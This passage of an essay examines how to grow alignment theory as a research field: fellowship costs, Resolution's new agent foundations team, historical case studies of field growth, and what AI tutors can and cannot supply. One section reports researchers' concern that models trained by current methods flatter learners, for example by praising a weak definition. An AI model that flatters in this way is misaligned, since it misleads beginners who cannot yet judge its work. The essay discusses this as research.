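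Other mathematicians could do what Murfet did, and governments can pay for some of their time. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) describes UK AISI's Alignment Project, which offered grants of up to £1 million to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science. A professor with such a grant could take on a student for several years without leaving the university. The project had £30 million, enough for thirty grants of the maximum size.

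### What another year costs

Some programmes would rather provide the missing time themselves. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd of MATS describes "Connectors", who link theory to experiment and sometimes start new lines of research. He thought training them ideally takes 12 to 24 months. MATS offered ten weeks and, at the time, an optional four more months, and it chose fellows to suit its mentors' preferences rather than for the fellows' own ideas. He added that employers had little demand for Connectors, so even a perfect two-year programme might leave its graduates looking for work.

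In AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), the organisers asked for $179,520 to run a month-long seminar for a planned 35 people, or about $5,100 each. To also support about ten of the participants as fellows for another 11 months, they asked for $1,616,120 in total. The difference is roughly $144,000 per fellow, as much as the Buterin award pays a doctoral student in stipend over three and a half years, though a university covers costs that AFFINE would have to pay itself.

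There was also a minimal version for $240,000 in total. The extra $60,000 would have housed perhaps three to seven fellows at a charity-run residence in Blackpool, with very small stipends, at a total cost of $9,000 to $20,000 per fellow. The organisers estimated that the seminar alone would do 44% as much good as the full fellowship, and the minimal version 70%. On those figures, the first $60,000 beyond the seminar would add almost as much good as the next $1.4 million. One organiser later admitted that they had probably overestimated what they could do with so little money. Many of the best applicants might also turn down a year of very low pay.

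Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researched alignment at MIRI for about seven years, urged donors to pay for at least the minimal version. He argued that learning to approach the real problem probably takes several years, so much of what people learned in the month might go to waste without something longer afterwards. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, doubted that the organisers knew which skills to teach. His own students kept escaping into tractable but unimportant problems, or into linear algebra, which is hard but has a clear path. The organisers replied that they knew of this danger and would work on such skills during the longer fellowship, though they did not expect most people to acquire them.

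A year that a fellow spends escaping into linear algebra, as Mayer fears, costs as much as any other. His objection also suggests that a longer fellowship needs mentors throughout. A private donor paid for the seminar but not for the fellowship, which in full would cost about 1% of Resolution's grant. When AFFINE later asked for money to prepare the next seminar and look for mentors and funding, its core team of three proposed to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months.

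### Posts for people who are already trained

Resolution has the money to offer the kind of long-term positions that MIRI's former researchers lost. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to pay well above the usual rates at universities and nonprofits. Jeremy Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the new team will continue in the spirit of MIRI's agent foundations team. The other members are Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Demski's question about trust is one of the team's first projects.

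The arrangement should avoid some of MIRI's isolation. Resolution wants several research areas in one place, each with a director who has considerable freedom to choose topics and hire. A theorist who studies trust could have lunch with someone who studies how networks learn, and would have to explain why the work matters. But for now every salary comes from Coefficient Giving. Of the grant, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. If the grantmaker lost interest, the theorists would be in much the same position as MIRI's were in 2024.

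Beginners gain less from these posts. Resolution says it does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship, and admits that hiring experienced researchers may reduce opportunities for everyone else. Gillen's team hopes to take interns and junior researchers later, but it could do a little teaching sooner. If each of the five members took two fellows a year for ten weeks and gave each fellow three hours a week, the teaching would take 300 hours a year, or around 3% of the team's working time.

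### How long did other fields take?

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied how young fields grew, choosing cases partly because they resembled AI risk research at the time. His main, rather encouraging finding is that the obvious methods, such as paying for fellowships, workshops, professorships and research centres, often work.

Bioethics developed fastest of the academic fields Muehlhauser describes. Donors and a government agency funded the Hastings Center, which was founded in 1969 and soon published the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Institute followed in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. He estimates that the early funders achieved this with $10 million to $20 million.

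They had an unusual opportunity. New treatments and research scandals had raised urgent questions, most doctors didn't want to spend time on them, and government commissions and courts needed somebody to consult. Alignment theorists have urgent questions too, but AI companies are already answering them in their own way, with far larger budgets. A government that wants advice on whether a model is safe can ask the company's researchers.

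Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, took much longer. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s and joined mainstream legal scholarship only in the 1980s. One of its successful programmes paid economics students to take law degrees, which gave them credentials from another field, and 16 of its 33 fellows got academic posts. The early research was also easy. One scholar recalled getting tenure for pointing out, in bankruptcy law, that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Lawyers could see at once why that mattered to them, but the relevance of a theorem about agents is seldom so obvious.

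A field can also have journals and still be short of people. By the early 1980s, American geriatrics had journals, textbooks and professional societies, but too few specialists for an ageing population. The John A. Hartford Foundation then spent $451 million on the field over about thirty years. It also tried to get questions about older patients into licensing exams, so that medical schools would have a reason to teach geriatrics.

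Two of the fields Muehlhauser examined, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, grew very little. Cryonics freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology would use tiny machines to build things atom by atom. Advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much science, and they were dismissive of scientists in the closest fields, who then excluded them. Cryobiologists, for example, changed the rules of their professional society so that cryonicists could not join, according to a cryonicist's account. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much any of this mattered, since the two fields may have stalled simply because their central claims are doubtful.

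Alignment theorists sometimes talk about their neighbours in this way. Before joining Resolution, Hänni praised AFFINE's plan by complaining that almost all the other programmes mostly produce "coding minions for ML labs". The complaint may be fair, but alignment theorists who hope to use doctoral places in computer science have a practical reason to be polite, because those programmes' graduates will referee papers and sit on hiring panels.

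Muehlhauser studied only bioethics at length and warns that his other accounts are more likely to be wrong. Successful fields also have more histories written about them, so his cases probably make growth look easier than it is. Even so, his cases suggest that a determined donor can set up a centre and a journal in two or three years, while getting ordinary universities to create posts takes fifteen years or more.

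### What AI could supply

Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. If he is right, conditions that take fifteen years to rebuild would not be in place by then, so it matters whether AI can replace them.

AI can already replace some of these conditions. A model can explain a textbook proof at any time, which leaves more of the weekly hour with the mentor for questions that only the mentor can answer. It can't explain ideas that John Wentworth has never written down, so write-ups like the one Gretta Duleba planned now help both human readers and the models that tutor them. AI reviews provide quick criticism, and Lean checks proofs. But the fellow still needs an income, which these tools don't provide.

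Resolution wants AI to do much of the research, with people directing many models that prove theorems and run experiments, much as a successful professor directs a large laboratory. It acknowledges that the hard part is knowing which theorems to prove and which definitions to use. People learn this through long experience and intensive mentorship, and Resolution thinks models are not yet as good at it as the best researchers. It hopes to gather experts, give them many chances to use their judgement, and collect data that models can learn from.

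Resolution would test ideas with both theory and experiment to catch mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 machine-made ideas are good, and that each test passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. After one test, 45 good ideas and 190 bad ones remain, so about one in five is good. If the second test makes its mistakes independently of the first, about 40 good ideas and 38 bad ones remain, so just over half are good.

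The calculation fails if both tests share a flaw. For example, a model might define trust as the ability to predict another agent's next move. It could prove a correct theorem about trust in this sense, and an experiment could confirm that agents that predict each other well behave as the theorem implies. The idea would pass both tests, although neither checks whether relying on the other agent is wise. Resolution concedes that when people or models rely on research taste, some mistakes will be very hard to catch.

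### Why relevance is the hard case

Engineers can train a model to write proofs because a computer can mark millions of attempts. To train it to judge relevance, they need people to do the marking, and those people disagree. A model trained by critics of the completeness axiom would rate theorems about utility maximisers as less relevant than a model trained by the axiom's defenders would. Averaging the two sets of marks would produce a model with moderate opinions, but not necessarily correct ones.

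Expert ratings also go out of date. If someone had asked Murfet to rate singular learning theory when Oldenziel's email finally reached him, he would have rated it irrelevant to alignment. He now spends most of his research time applying it. A model trained on his earlier rating might have discouraged the next student who asked about the theory.

Oesterheld is working on this problem. In his stream, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, fellows build sets of conceptual questions and test ways of training models on them. He and his colleagues expect AI companies' existing training to help little with such questions, and think it may even make models worse at them by encouraging flattery. Beginners are worse than mentors at noticing flattery, so if a model calls a weak definition "insightful", a fellow in week three may build the rest of the project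 on it.

Irving argues that people can usually tell whether a model's work is good, and correct it, only while the model is less capable than they are. Models surpass a beginner much sooner than an expert, so the person who most needs a substitute for a mentor is also the least able to judge its quality.

Models can still help a learner think about relevance if nobody treats their answers as final. A fellow could ask one for ten cases that a new definition of trust gets wrong, or for the best objection from someone who rejects the main assumption. The fellow can check a counterexample by working through it, as philosophy students do with the stopped clock. Building Oesterheld's question sets may also be good training, because the fellow has to work out what makes one argument better than another before a model can learn it.

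### A timetable

A public problem list is probably the easiest condition to rebuild. At the topologists' rate of about six person-hours per problem, a hundred problems in alignment theory would take 600 hours, or a working week for 15 people. Three times as long is a safer guess, because alignment theorists agree on far fewer definitions. Researchers in other fields could work on some of the problems. Resolution notes that research on heuristic arguments, such as ARC's, has been producing conjectures that complexity theorists may be able to settle, and they could also referee the answers. AI may solve many of the clearer problems soon after the list appears, so somebody would have to keep updating it.

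Refereeing will take longer to rebuild, even though the Alignment Journal is already open and donors have covered its first year. The founders estimate a cost of about $3,000 per paper, so reviewing a hundred papers a year would cost about $300,000. But reviewers need years of experience, and many of the best candidates are people whom fellowships want as mentors and Resolution wants as staff.

The table gives the earliest date a typical newcomer might benefit, assuming someone starts now and finds the money. The dates for referees and jobs rely heavily on Muehlhauser's cases and could be far too pessimistic if AI changes how universities and journals work.

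| Condition | When | Who could supply it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | Months | Fellows themselves, with Lean and AI models | Mostly computing |
| A first problem list | Months | Theorists from several groups, meeting for a few weeks | 600 to 1,800 expert hours per hundred problems |
| A year of funded time | Months | AFFINE or a similar programme | $9,000 to $144,000 per fellow |
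| A borrowed doctorate | A year or more to begin, then three to six years | Universities, with donors or governments | $40,000 a year plus tuition |
| Experienced referees | Years | The Alignment Journal and neighbouring fields | About $3,000 per paper, plus the reviewers' training |
| Jobs at several independent employers | Years, perhaps fifteen or more at universities | Universities, governments and more than one large donor | Tens of millions of dollars at least |
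| Agreement on relevance | Unknown | Theorists who disagree and keep answering one another | Unknown |
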